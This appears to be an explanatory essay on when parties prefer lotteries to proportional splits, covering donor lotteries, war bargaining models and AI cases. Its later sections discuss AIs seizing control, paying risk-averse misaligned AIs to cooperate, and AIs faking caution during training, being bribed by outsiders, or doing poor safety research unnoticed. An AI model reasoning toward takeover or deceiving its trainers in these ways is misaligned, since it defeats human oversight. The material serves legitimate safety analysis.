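Let c be the fraction of the total that a contest uses up, d the fraction that disappears because the parties divide, and g the fraction that trade adds after a division. For a linear party with a weight of p, the lottery is worth

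p(1 − c)

and the split is worth

p(1 − d + g).

The party strictly prefers the lottery only when d is greater than c + g. Suppose dividing wastes 10 percent of the total (d), a contest uses up 3 percent (c) and trade would add 2 percent (g). A party with a 20 percent claim values the lottery at 0.194 and the split at 0.184. A party with an 80 percent claim values them at 0.776 and 0.736. Both prefer the lottery because the size of the claim, p, multiplies both values and cancels out when they are compared.

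This assumes that everyone bears the losses in proportion to their claims. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob have equal claims on 100 star systems, and that dividing them would make Alice lose 10 systems and Bob none. Alice prefers a fair coin toss for everything, which gives her 50 systems on average instead of 40, and Bob is indifferent. If they weight the coin so that Bob wins 52 percent of the time, both strictly prefer the toss. If linear parties can adjust the odds or the shares, they can always agree on the method that leaves the larger total.

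The size of c depends on the kind of lottery. It is close to zero for a coin toss and can be large for a war, so a party may prefer a coin toss to a split and a split to a war.

### Losses from dividing

The simplest loss from dividing is a fixed cost that each party has to pay separately. Suppose two factions have claims of 80 and 20 percent on 100 star systems, and settling any of them requires a shipyard that costs as much as two systems. If they divide the systems, each builds its own shipyard, leaving them with 78 and 18. If they draw lots, only the winner needs a shipyard, so their expected winnings are 78.4 and 19.6. The smaller faction gains more from the draw because its own shipyard would take a tenth of its share.

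But the factions could also build one shipyard together and divide the remaining 98 systems, which gives them 78.4 and 19.6 for certain. Only the work that the parties have to do separately counts towards d. This is one difference between a fixed cost and the increasing returns of an agent that wants a single giant brain. Sharing a shipyard removes the factions' reason to gamble, but sharing one would not make two half-sized brains as good as one big one.

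Dividing sometimes wastes nearly everything. Suppose two islands share a budget that will pay for one sea wall. If each takes half, both walls are too low and the sea floods both islands, so d is 1. A coin toss for the whole budget keeps one island dry. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote about choices like this in his 2020 essay *Convex and Concave Dispositions*. When a half-measure is worse than either extreme, picking an extreme at random is better than compromising. If the islanders are willing to live together, they can also protect one island and divide its land.

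Dividing a territory can be expensive too. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that states may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever costs more than the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose two states divide a territory and each spends 5 percent of its income every year on its army, while a war would destroy two years' income from the whole territory and leave the winner with nobody to guard against. After 40 years, the armies have cost as much as the war would have. Whether war is cheaper overall depends on how patient the states are. If they discount future income at 3 percent a year, the armies cost about 1.7 years' income in present value, which is less than the war, but at 2 percent they cost 2.5 years' income, which is more.

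Fixed costs should matter much less when the parties are dividing billions of galaxies, since a second shipyard would be a trivial expense. The share of resources spent guarding borders may not shrink in the same way, because a larger territory needs more guards. Tomasik suggests that the factions settle the division before launching the first self-replicating probes, when bargaining is easiest. They could take separate regions, which would be hard to police, or send the same mixture of factions everywhere. Factions in a mixed galaxy can keep one another in check, although one might still wipe out the others before help could arrive.

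### Donor lotteries

Charitable donors face a division loss when choosing a charity takes about as much work for a small gift as for a large one. Suppose ten donors each plan to give $10,000, and each would need 20 hours of research, worth $50 an hour, to choose well. If they choose separately, the research costs the group $10,000, or 10 percent of the total. In a donor lottery, they pool their money and draw one donor, with odds proportional to their gifts, to decide where all of it goes. Only the winner does the research, which costs $1,000, or 1 percent of the total.

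In the formula, d is 0.1 and c is 0.01, so a linear donor should prefer the draw, despite a 90 percent chance of having no say over the money. A commenter on *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* (2025) makes the same argument without the numbers. The commenter would scale up each donation if they had ten times the money, and would expect about the same good from every dollar. A 10 percent chance of ten times the money therefore does as much good on average, for a tenth of the effort.

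The commenter adds that a casino would work almost as well, except that roulette loses money on average. A bet on a single number on a European wheel has an expected loss of 2.7 percent of the stake, which is still much less than the donors in the example would spend on separate research.

Donor lotteries became popular among effective altruists, who try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020), the winner of their first one, held in 2016–17, describes turning about $5,000 into about $46,000. The winner would have spent a couple of hours choosing among familiar organisations for the smaller sum, but the larger one made it worth searching for projects that would do something different because of the money. About $25,000 went to a Czech effective altruism group, which had relied entirely on volunteers and used the money to hire a full-time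 employee. The winner thinks this would otherwise have taken at least eight more months.

Because of the search, the winner took more than three years to give all the money away, and estimates that the unspent funds would have grown by at least $5,000 more in a share index. That is about 11 percent of the prize, as much as the ten donors would have wasted by working separately. A donor lottery saves duplicated effort, but c should include the winner's time and any delay.

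Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. Its *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) reports that the organisation had run 16 donor lotteries since 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings. The pots listed in its *Donor Lottery* ranged from $20,000 to $2 million.

Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno (2024), in *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*, describe the last of them. The pot was $200,000, so a $1,000 donation bought a 0.5 percent chance of directing it. The organisers accepted only payments they had confirmed by a fixed date, one week before the draw, so nobody could lose and then refuse to pay. They took the winning number from a public source of random numbers at a pre-announced time, which made the result hard to rig. Twenty-one donors gave $108,577.65, and one of them won the right to direct the full $200,000.

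An anonymous critic argues in *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* that a randomly chosen donor is unlikely to beat a professional grantmaker after a week's work, and might need around 500 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $25,000, which is a quarter of a $100,000 pot or an eighth of a $200,000 pot. The critic prefers EA Funds, where specialists choose grants for many donors. A lottery winner can pass the money on to such a fund, but the critic has seen no evidence that winners do.

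Jeff Kaufman raises a similar doubt in *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* (2022). He once had enough money to give away to justify a lot of research, but he did little, it didn't change his views, and he gave to the same places he would have with much less. If other donors are like him, dividing the money loses very little, and the lottery has almost no advantage over giving directly. He thinks the case for lotteries was stronger in 2016, when far fewer people worked full time on allocating this kind of money.

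Giving What We Can stopped running the lotteries in 2025 to concentrate on its pledge, but said it still saw potential in many of the projects it was closing, so its decision is weak evidence about whether lotteries work. The comparison with a professional fund is more important, because a fund also avoids duplicated research and involves no gamble. But a fund only helps donors who agree closely enough for one manager to serve them all. A deep ecologist and an animal welfarist who disagree about what counts as a good grant would have to divide their money or draw lots for it.

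### War as a costly lottery

War is the clearest case where c is large. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight when fighting is costly for both sides. If they could agree beforehand on the result the war would have produced, both would save the cost of fighting, even if each expects to gain more from the war than it loses.

We can work out which divisions both sides prefer to war. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them, and A would win all of it with probability p. War would cost A an amount a and cost B an amount b. If both are risk-neutral, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A division that gives A a share x leaves B with 1 − x, so A accepts when

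x ≥ p − a,

and B accepts when 1 − x ≥ 1 − p − b, which is the same as

x ≤ p + b.

Every share for A between p − a and p + b is therefore at least as good as war for both sides. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and war would cost A 0.05 and B 0.10, they can settle on any share for A between 55 and 70 percent. This bargaining range is a + b wide, which is the total cost of the war.

In Powell's slightly different version, fighting destroys a fixed fraction c of the territory's value. The range then runs from p(1 − c) to p(1 − c) + c. With p at 60 percent and c at 10 percent, A would accept anything above 54 percent, and B would concede anything up to 64 percent. The proportional split, 60 percent, always lies inside the range. As c falls towards zero, the range shrinks to that single point, and parties with linear utility are again indifferent between fighting and the proportional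 split.

The destruction from war can also outweigh a love of winning. If two states have equal odds of winning a prize worth 1, and victory itself is worth another 0.1 to the winner, each would prefer a coin toss that destroys nothing to an equal split. But if war would destroy a tenth of everything, including the pleasure of victory, fighting is worth only 0.495 to each, less than the 0.5 each would get from the split. Fearon allows for a related exception when he says that war wastes resources unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake.

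Peaceful bargains exist, but states don't always find them. One reason, according to Fearon, is that each state knows things about its own strength that it has reasons to hide or exaggerate. Suppose B doesn't know whether A's chance of winning is 40 or 60 percent, and thinks both equally likely. War would destroy 10 percent of the territory's value, so a weak A would accept 36 percent of the territory, and a strong A would insist on 54 percent. If B offers 54 percent, it is sure to keep 46 percent. If it offers 36 percent, it keeps 64 percent when A is weak and fights a war worth 36 percent to it when A is strong, for an average of 50 percent.

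B therefore makes the lower offer and accepts a 50 percent risk of war. A strong A can't avoid the war by announcing its strength, because a weak A would say the same thing. B is risk-neutral and would prefer peace on the right terms, but it gambles on the size of the offer because it doesn't know the smallest one A will accept.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

Some disputes seem to allow no division. Fearon's examples include abortion and which prince should sit on the throne of Spain, although he doesn't find either wholly convincing. If the only possible settlements give one side everything, none may lie inside the bargaining range. With the numbers above, B could expect 0.36 from fighting but gets nothing if A takes the throne, and A could expect 0.54 from fighting but gets nothing if B takes it.

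Fearon thinks this explanation of war is logically possible but weaker than the others. States can usually link a dispute to other issues or pay the losing side, and in principle they could take turns or choose a settlement at random. A lottery fully solves the problem for risk-neutral states. If A has a 60 percent chance of the throne and B has a 40 percent chance, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and both do better than they would by fighting. Any chance for A between 54 and 64 percent would also be better for both than fighting, as would any share in that range if they were dividing a territory.

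Powell concludes that a bargaining range exists even when the stakes are indivisible or the states are risk-seeking. However, the states may not be able to commit to the agreement. Suppose A and B hold the draw. If A loses, it has nothing, but war is still worth 0.54 to it. If B loses, war is worth 0.36 to it. Either loser would therefore want to fight, unless losing the draw also took away its power to do so.

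A division doesn't have this weakness if the balance of power stays the same. When A has 60 percent of the territory and B has 40 percent, neither would gain by going to war, so neither needs a promise from the other. Two risk-neutral states might therefore choose to divide even though the draw has the same expected value, because only the division holds without enforcement. Donor lotteries avoid this problem by collecting the money before the draw. States have no third party that can hold their armies, and if one existed, it could keep everything for itself.

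### When power is changing

A division stops being self-enforcing when one side expects to become much stronger. Suppose B has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 percent chance from next year on, and war always destroys 10 percent of what is at stake. Controlling the territory this year is worth a tenth of its total value. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.63 of the total. If it waits, A will insist next year on at least 63 percent of what is left, so B will keep at most 37 percent. Even if A lets B have the whole territory this year, B gets at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.37, or about 0.43, which is less than it expects from attacking now.

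B therefore attacks. A would be better off promising B 65 percent permanently, since A expects only 0.27 if attacked, but once A is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. Powell argues that such large, rapid shifts in power explain several sorts of war. They also explain fighting over land that will make its owner stronger, such as Czechoslovakia, which the powers bargained over at Munich in 1938.

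He thinks this explains long wars better than hidden information does. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength and resolve. Britain's path to war in 1939 also fits badly with models that rely on hidden information alone. In those models, a state that knows the smallest concession its rival will accept always prefers to make it. But British leaders became less willing to make concessions as they grew more certain of Hitler's aims.

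A draw would settle the matter before power shifts and would need no lasting promise from the winner. But the loser would have to give up everything at the moment of the draw, when it could still fight.

### Conflict between people and AI systems

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to AI systems whose abilities are broadly human and whose goals conflict with ours. Peace would leave more to share than war here too, so war would need one of the usual causes. He expects those causes to be especially strong.

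Both sides may misjudge their chances because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and people and AIs may interpret the same evidence differently. AI systems may also gain power quickly and in sudden jumps, for instance by improving themselves. Humans would then be in B's position, worrying that any bargain made today would last only until the AIs were strong enough to demand a better one.

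Goldstein is also concerned about limits on fighting. States at war can sometimes agree to spare cities or civilians, partly because each has its own to protect. An AI may have neither, and the two sides could struggle to agree on rules both would follow. Without such rules, the war would be more destructive, which raises c in the formula. A larger c widens the range of acceptable bargains, but it also increases the loss if bargaining fails.

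Goldstein restricts his argument to AIs of roughly human power, because fighting destroys less when the two sides are very unequal. People have no reason to negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. Suppose an AI has a 99 percent chance of winning, and fighting would destroy only 0.1 percent of the total. The AI would accept any share above 98.9 percent, and humans would concede up to 99.0 percent. If the AI instead believes its chance is 99.2 percent while humans still think it is 99, no division satisfies both. If the war would destroy 10 percent of the total, the same disagreement wouldn't prevent a deal, because the AI would accept about 89 percent.

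Most of his proposed remedies are meant to remove the causes of failed bargaining. People could measure AI capabilities more carefully, limit how fast they grow, and design AIs that interpret evidence as humans do. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory or a place in democratic institutions. These measures could help even with a risk-neutral AI, which would choose peace if it could rely on peace to preserve even a little of what fighting would destroy.

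### Gains from trade

Linear parties also prefer to divide if they can gain by trading afterwards. Tomasik's paperclip maximiser needs planets for their iron and carbon, while the faction that wants flourishing needs stars to power its simulations. Suppose there are 100 of each, and the paperclip maximiser values a planet at 3 and a star at 1, while the other faction values them the other way round. Everything is worth 400 to each, so a coin toss for it is worth 200. An equal split is also worth 200 to each, but trading planets for stars raises that to 300. In the formula, g is 0.5, and neither would accept less than a 75 percent chance of everything instead.

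A single use of resources can sometimes serve both parties. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. People who care only about happiness and people who care mostly about wisdom could both be more satisfied with this society than if each group built its own with half the resources.

Forethought expects few gains from trade between parties whose values are linear in resources. If each party's most efficient use of resources is highly specific, a compromise will rarely do much better than letting each use its own share. Similar values can even make trade harder. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, no single act of worship serves both, and each might gain more by trading with an environmentalist. The paperclip maximiser and its rival can still swap planets for stars because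 they need different resources, but two factions that both need iron-rich planets can't gain from such a swap.

Negotiation can also shrink the total. Forethought warns that one party might threaten to create things the other hates unless it gets a larger share. Any threats it carries out reduce g, and enough damage makes g negative.

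## When the other party has diminishing returns

A linear party can gain from a settlement even if there is no fight to avoid and nothing to trade, as long as the other party dislikes risk. The cautious party will give up part of its expected share for certainty. The linear party is indifferent to risk, so it gains whatever it receives for taking the risk on.

### The linear party as insurer

Suppose Alice values a share of the resources at its square root, Bob values a share in proportion to its size, and a fair coin toss decides who gets everything. The toss is worth 0.5 to each, so Alice would accept a guaranteed quarter of the resources instead, and Bob would accept a guaranteed half. Both therefore do better than the toss if Alice is guaranteed between 25 and 50 percent and Bob gets the rest.

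Tomasik compares this to buying insurance. An insurance company is roughly risk-neutral about a few million dollars and its customers are not, so both benefit from the policy. Bob could leave the coin toss in place and sell Alice a policy on it. If she wins, she hands him 63 percent of the resources, and if she loses, he hands her 37 percent. She ends up with 37 percent either way, 13 percentage points less than her average without the policy.

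These figures come from the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without one. If Alice's share is s, the product is

(√s − 0.5)(0.5 − s).

The product of Alice's and Bob's gains over the toss is largest when √s is about 0.61, where s is Alice's share. Alice then gets about 37 percent and Bob about 63 percent. This split is worth 0.61 to Alice and 0.63 to Bob, compared with 0.5 each from the toss.

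Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list four conditions and note that only this solution satisfies all four. Rescaling a party's utilities does not change the agreement. No other agreement would be better for one party without being worse for another. Parties in identical positions do equally well. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen does not change the agreement. The rescaling condition matters here because Alice and Bob have no common unit of value.

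Bob earns his premium only because the alternative is a gamble. If he and Alice start from an equal split, she already has certainty and no reason to accept less than half. So although Bob is indifferent between the toss and the equal split, he has a reason to argue for the toss, since Alice will accept a smaller share to avoid it. He can also bargain hard, because if she rejects a low offer, they toss the coin and he still expects half. Alice has a reason to hide her dislike of risk, because if Bob believed her returns were linear too, he could not expect to get more than half.

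The gains are largest when the cautious party is easy to satisfy. Suppose 1 percent of the resources would give Alice everything she wants, and below that level her value is proportional to her share. She would accept half a percent in place of the coin toss. The Nash bargain gives her the full 1 percent and Bob 99 percent, so both do about twice as well as with the toss. Tomasik thinks many egoists are like Alice, because they mostly want one immortal copy of themselves. He suggests that they could bargain together, as people do in a group insurance plan, to avoid negotiating one by one.

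Insurance can also improve on an equal split if the total is uncertain. Suppose 100 or 300 star systems are equally likely to be within reach. An equal split gives Alice 50 or 150 systems, and if she values them at the square root of their number, this gamble is worth as much to her as about 93 systems for certain. Bob could guarantee her 95 whatever the total is. He would then keep 5 or 205, an average of 105, 5 more than he would expect from the equal split.

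### Paying a risk-averse AI

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by Forethought in June 2026, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose making the other party cautious. They are concerned about an AI that has goals its developers did not intend and might either cooperate with people or try to seize control.

If such an AI were risk-neutral and had an even chance of success, it would cooperate only for more than half of the universe, as with the paperclip maximiser. Giving it that much would be a great loss and could put it in a position to take the rest. The AI might also not believe the offer. A linear AI that thinks it has a chance p of succeeding and a chance q of receiving the promised share will cooperate only for a share larger than p/q. If p is 50 percent and q is 51 percent, it would want more than 98 percent of the universe.

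Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion, the name for exponential curves like the earlier one, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where α sets how cautious the AI is. With α at 0.01, an even chance of controlling the universe is worth 0.5. A 51 percent chance of receiving x dollars is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)). This is greater than 0.5 when e^(−0.01x) is less than 1/51, which means that x has to be above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. In general, the AI cooperates if

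x > (1/α) ln(q/(q − p)).

The table shows how much each AI would want if it had an even chance of taking over.

| Chance that people pay | Linear AI's price | Risk-averse AI's price |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% of the universe | $393 |
| 60% | 83% | $179 |
| 75% | 67% | $110 |
| 99% | 51% | $70 |

Neither AI will accept any offer if it thinks payment is no more likely than a successful takeover, so risk aversion doesn't create deals where none were possible. It does reduce the payment needed for a deal from most of the universe to a few hundred dollars.

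The payment could also be a wage. If the AI discounts future income at 10 percent a year, $394 today is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day. For an AI that produces 100 tokens (word fragments) per second, that is about 1.2 cents per million tokens, roughly 0.1 percent of what leading companies charge for their best models. Forethought suggests paying much more than the minimum, partly in case the estimate of the AI's caution is wrong and partly because AIs may have interests that matter morally.

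An AI can be too cautious to cooperate. Suppose it can either steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394. It cooperates if its risk aversion α is 0.01, but steals if α is 0.1, because $10 already gives it most of the utility it could ever have.

Forethought prefers the exponential curve to others with diminishing returns because the AI's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on its wealth. A square-root agent that refuses to gamble $100 when it is poor may accept the same gamble when it is rich, whereas an AI with the exponential curve does not become keener to take risks as it saves its wages. The AI also has less reason to abandon its caution when offered many gambles. Some cautious agents would refuse a favourable gamble once but accept a long series of them, since the risks average out. An agent with the exponential curve that refuses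 each of several independent gambles also refuses the whole series.

### Objections to making AIs cautious

The proposal fails if the AI is almost certain to win. A guaranteed payment of $800 has a utility of about 0.9997 for the AI with α at 0.01, so it would rebel only if its chance of success was above 99.97 percent. But if it were only 99 percent sure that people would pay, a 99.5 percent chance of taking over would be better than any promised payment. Forethought accepts this and hopes that weaker AIs will already have revealed their goals or done useful safety research in return for payment.

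Critics reply that caution may only postpone rebellion until it is likely to succeed. They would rather some AIs attempted a takeover early, when it would probably fail, because a failed attempt would be strong evidence of danger. Thornley answers that people can catch such an AI only by risking that it succeeds. A cautious AI could provide evidence more safely. For instance, anyone with access to it could give it $100, tell it to donate the money to a named charity, promise not to punish it, and see whether it spends the money on something else. The critics are probably right that a failed takeover would alarm a government more, but that has to be weighed against the chance of a successful one.

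Another worry is that outsiders could bribe a cautious AI as cheaply as its developers can pay it. Forethought points out that outsiders could not outbid the developers by promising more, because the AI prefers a chance of $394 to a slightly lower chance of the whole universe. Developers can also build a record of keeping their promises, which outsiders cannot easily do. But an outsider whom the AI trusted more than its developers could bribe it with a modest sum.

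Payment also works best when people can judge what they are buying. A misaligned AI could do poor research on AI safety and still be paid if nobody noticed. Forethought suggests paying for such work later, when people can assess it. If payment comes after five years and the AI discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the $394 must rise to about $633 to make up for the delay.

A cautious AI may cooperate even when taking over would do more to prevent a disaster. Forethought considers an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and faces a 20 percent risk that someone will make 2,000 red ones. If it rebels, it has an even chance of winning and removing the danger, so the risk falls to 10 percent. If it cooperates, the risk stays at 20 percent, but 51 percent of the time it will have a payment to spend on 394 blue paperclips. The risk of a disaster with no blue paperclips to offset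 it is then 9.8 percent. The AI cares so much about softening a disaster that it narrowly prefers to cooperate.

This reply does not cover every case. Forethought concedes that a cautious AI might disobey an instruction that would make a very small risk of catastrophe a thousand times larger, and advises against giving an AI both this kind of caution and the goal of maximising welfare.

The hardest objection to answer is that the training might not work. An AI with ambitious goals could pretend to be cautious during training, then rebel when it had a real opportunity. Forethought thinks this is less likely than when training for other traits, because caution is simple to teach and compatible with almost any goal. An AI that wants only paperclips is still safe to bargain with if it is cautious enough about them. But developers can't safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over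 the world, so they would have to rely on its choices about much smaller sums.

### One AI with many principals

Diminishing returns also simplify the choice for an AI that acts for several principals. Suppose the principals' weights add up to 1 and the resources can be divided without loss. If no principal is risk-seeking, the proportional split is at least as good for each of them as the proportional lottery.

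To prove this, take a principal with weight p and value function u. Since the principal is not risk-seeking, u is either linear or concave, so for any two shares x and y,

u(px + (1 − p)y) ≥ p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y).

Now set x = 1 (everything) and y = 0 (nothing). The left side becomes u(p), the value of the split, and the right side becomes the value of the lottery. The same reasoning applies to every principal, and the AI can give all of them their shares at once because the weights add up to 1.

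A principal with linear utility values the equal split and the lottery equally, while one with strictly diminishing returns prefers the split. If 99 principals have linear utility and one has strictly diminishing returns, the split is therefore better for that one and no worse for the other 99.

The proof also works if the principals care about what happens to one another's shares. The proportional split is the weighted average of the allocations the lottery could produce. A principal whose value function is linear or concave over whole allocations, including other people's shares, therefore values the split at least as much as the lottery.

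When some principals share aims, they can coordinate their spending. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* describes a procedure for voters who each control an equal part of a budget. Each voter repeatedly redistributes their part among the projects they approve of, in proportion to those projects' current total funding. Suppose one voter likes only parks, two like only libraries and the fourth likes both. If the fourth voter starts by splitting their money equally, parks get 37.5 percent of the budget. The voter then gradually moves money to libraries, and the parks' share settles at one-third. The procedure always leads to the budget that maximises the product of the voters' utilities, as in Nash's solution for bargainers.

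If dividing wastes some of the resources, a linear principal prefers the lottery unless someone compensates it. Alice can compensate Bob because together they need only 75 percent of the resources to do as well as they would with the coin toss, 25 percent for her and 50 percent for him. Both can gain from dividing as long as it wastes less than a quarter of the total.

The AI could instead work out a Nash bargain that starts from the lottery, but it would need to know each principal's attitude to risk, and cautious principals would have a reason to lie about theirs. The proportional split doesn't require this information.

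### Maximising a weighted sum

An AI that maximises a weighted sum of its principals' values will often neither divide the resources nor draw lots. Suppose two linear principals have weights of 60 and 40 percent. If the first gets a share s, the sum is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s.

This sum is largest when s is 1, so the first principal gets everything and the second has no chance of winning. The total is then 0.6, whereas the proportional split and the proportional lottery both give 0.52. The first principal also gets everything when the weights are 51 and 49 percent. With equal weights, the sum is 0.5 for every division and every lottery, so the rule gives no reason to prefer any of them.

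If both principals value a share at its square root, weights of 60 and 40 percent give a split of about 69 to 31. If both value a share at its logarithm, the split is exactly 60 to 40. A weighted sum can therefore produce a proportional split, but only if returns diminish at the right rate.

The rule also depends on how the AI compares the principals' values. If Alice and Bob have equal weights and the AI measures each one's value from 0 to 1, it maximises √s + (1 − s), which gives Alice a quarter of the resources. This is as good for her as the coin toss, so Bob gets all the benefit of avoiding the gamble. If the AI counts Alice's values double, she gets everything, whereas the Nash bargain would stay the same.

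### Dividing between moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces the same choice. Lloyd's investment banker, torn 60 to 40 between global health and future generations, in effect acts for two parties. Lloyd assumes only that neither theory is risk-loving, which is enough to make the 60/40 division at least as good as a lottery with the same odds under each theory.

Many philosophers would maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of how strongly each theory recommends an option, weighted by one's confidence in the theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply this to Jane, who has 60 percent confidence in a theory that favours deworming pills and 40 percent in one that favours soup kitchens. On each theory, a dollar does five times as much good at the charity it favours as at the other. If Jane gives d percent of her money to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness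 is 260 + 0.8d, which is 308 if she divides her money 60 to 40 and 340 if she gives everything to deworming.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should divide the money. They model each theory as an agent who owns a share equal to her confidence in that theory, and who gives up the right to spend that share only in return for something better. For example, one agent might want more births and the other fewer. If each spends its share on its favourite project, the effects cancel out and both think the money has achieved nothing. Both would rather spend it all on malaria nets, so they agree to do that.

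The result of bargaining can be very different if the fallback is a lottery instead of fixed shares. Lloyd supposes that the global health theory values a share of the money at its square root, while the other theory values it linearly. A sure 36 percent is then worth as much to the global health theory as a 60 percent chance of everything. If the fallback is a lottery with that chance, a weighted version of the Nash solution gives the theory only about half of the money. If the fallback is a 60/40 split, the theory keeps its 60 percent. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose influence because it is cautious.

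Some people may suspect that dividing donations is only a habit. Lloyd notes that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, which makes little sense. He replies that his intuition about moral theories survives reflection better than intuitions about investments do. His reply will not persuade people who lack the intuition, but anyone who would otherwise draw lots has a better reason to divide, since none of the theories ranks the division below the lottery.

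Some choices can't be usefully divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flood that threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals inside it, partly blocking both kills them all, and doing nothing saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. On one theory, all the animals count equally, and on the other, a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. A coin toss between the shafts has an average value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Doing nothing has a value of 18 and 9, so both theories rank it above the toss, although neither ranks it first. When no such compromise is available, Lloyd uses a proportional lottery, which gives each theory a chance of deciding equal to the person's confidence in it.

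### One superintelligence or many

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare two futures in which each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. In one, a single superintelligence defeats all the others and has a 10 percent chance of being on our side. In the other, there are very many superintelligences, and about 10 percent of them are on our side.

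If aligned AIs control resources in proportion to their numbers, the choice is between a 10 percent chance of everything and a sure tenth. Someone with linear returns would be indifferent, but someone who values a share at its square root would value the sure tenth at 0.32 and the gamble at 0.1, and so would prefer the sure tenth.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a future with many superintelligences, because humanity could survive with only a minority of them on its side and might have influence as part of a coalition, as small states do. If so, a small amount of influence might be enough for survival, which is a reason to expect diminishing returns to influence.

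A future with many superintelligences could bring long wars in which people die as bystanders. Under square-root utility, the sure tenth would still be the better choice unless conflict destroyed more than 90 percent of the resources. A party with linear utility would prefer the single superintelligence if conflict destroyed any resources, provided that the single winner's victory destroyed none.

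The comparison also depends on the AIs' values being independent. If each superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, there is a 35 percent chance that none of 10 independent ones is aligned, and about a 0.5 percent chance with 50. But developers may train many AIs in similar ways, so that most are aligned or most are not. If their values all depended on a single success or failure in training, even a thousand superintelligences would have a 10 percent chance of all being aligned and a 90 percent chance of none being aligned.
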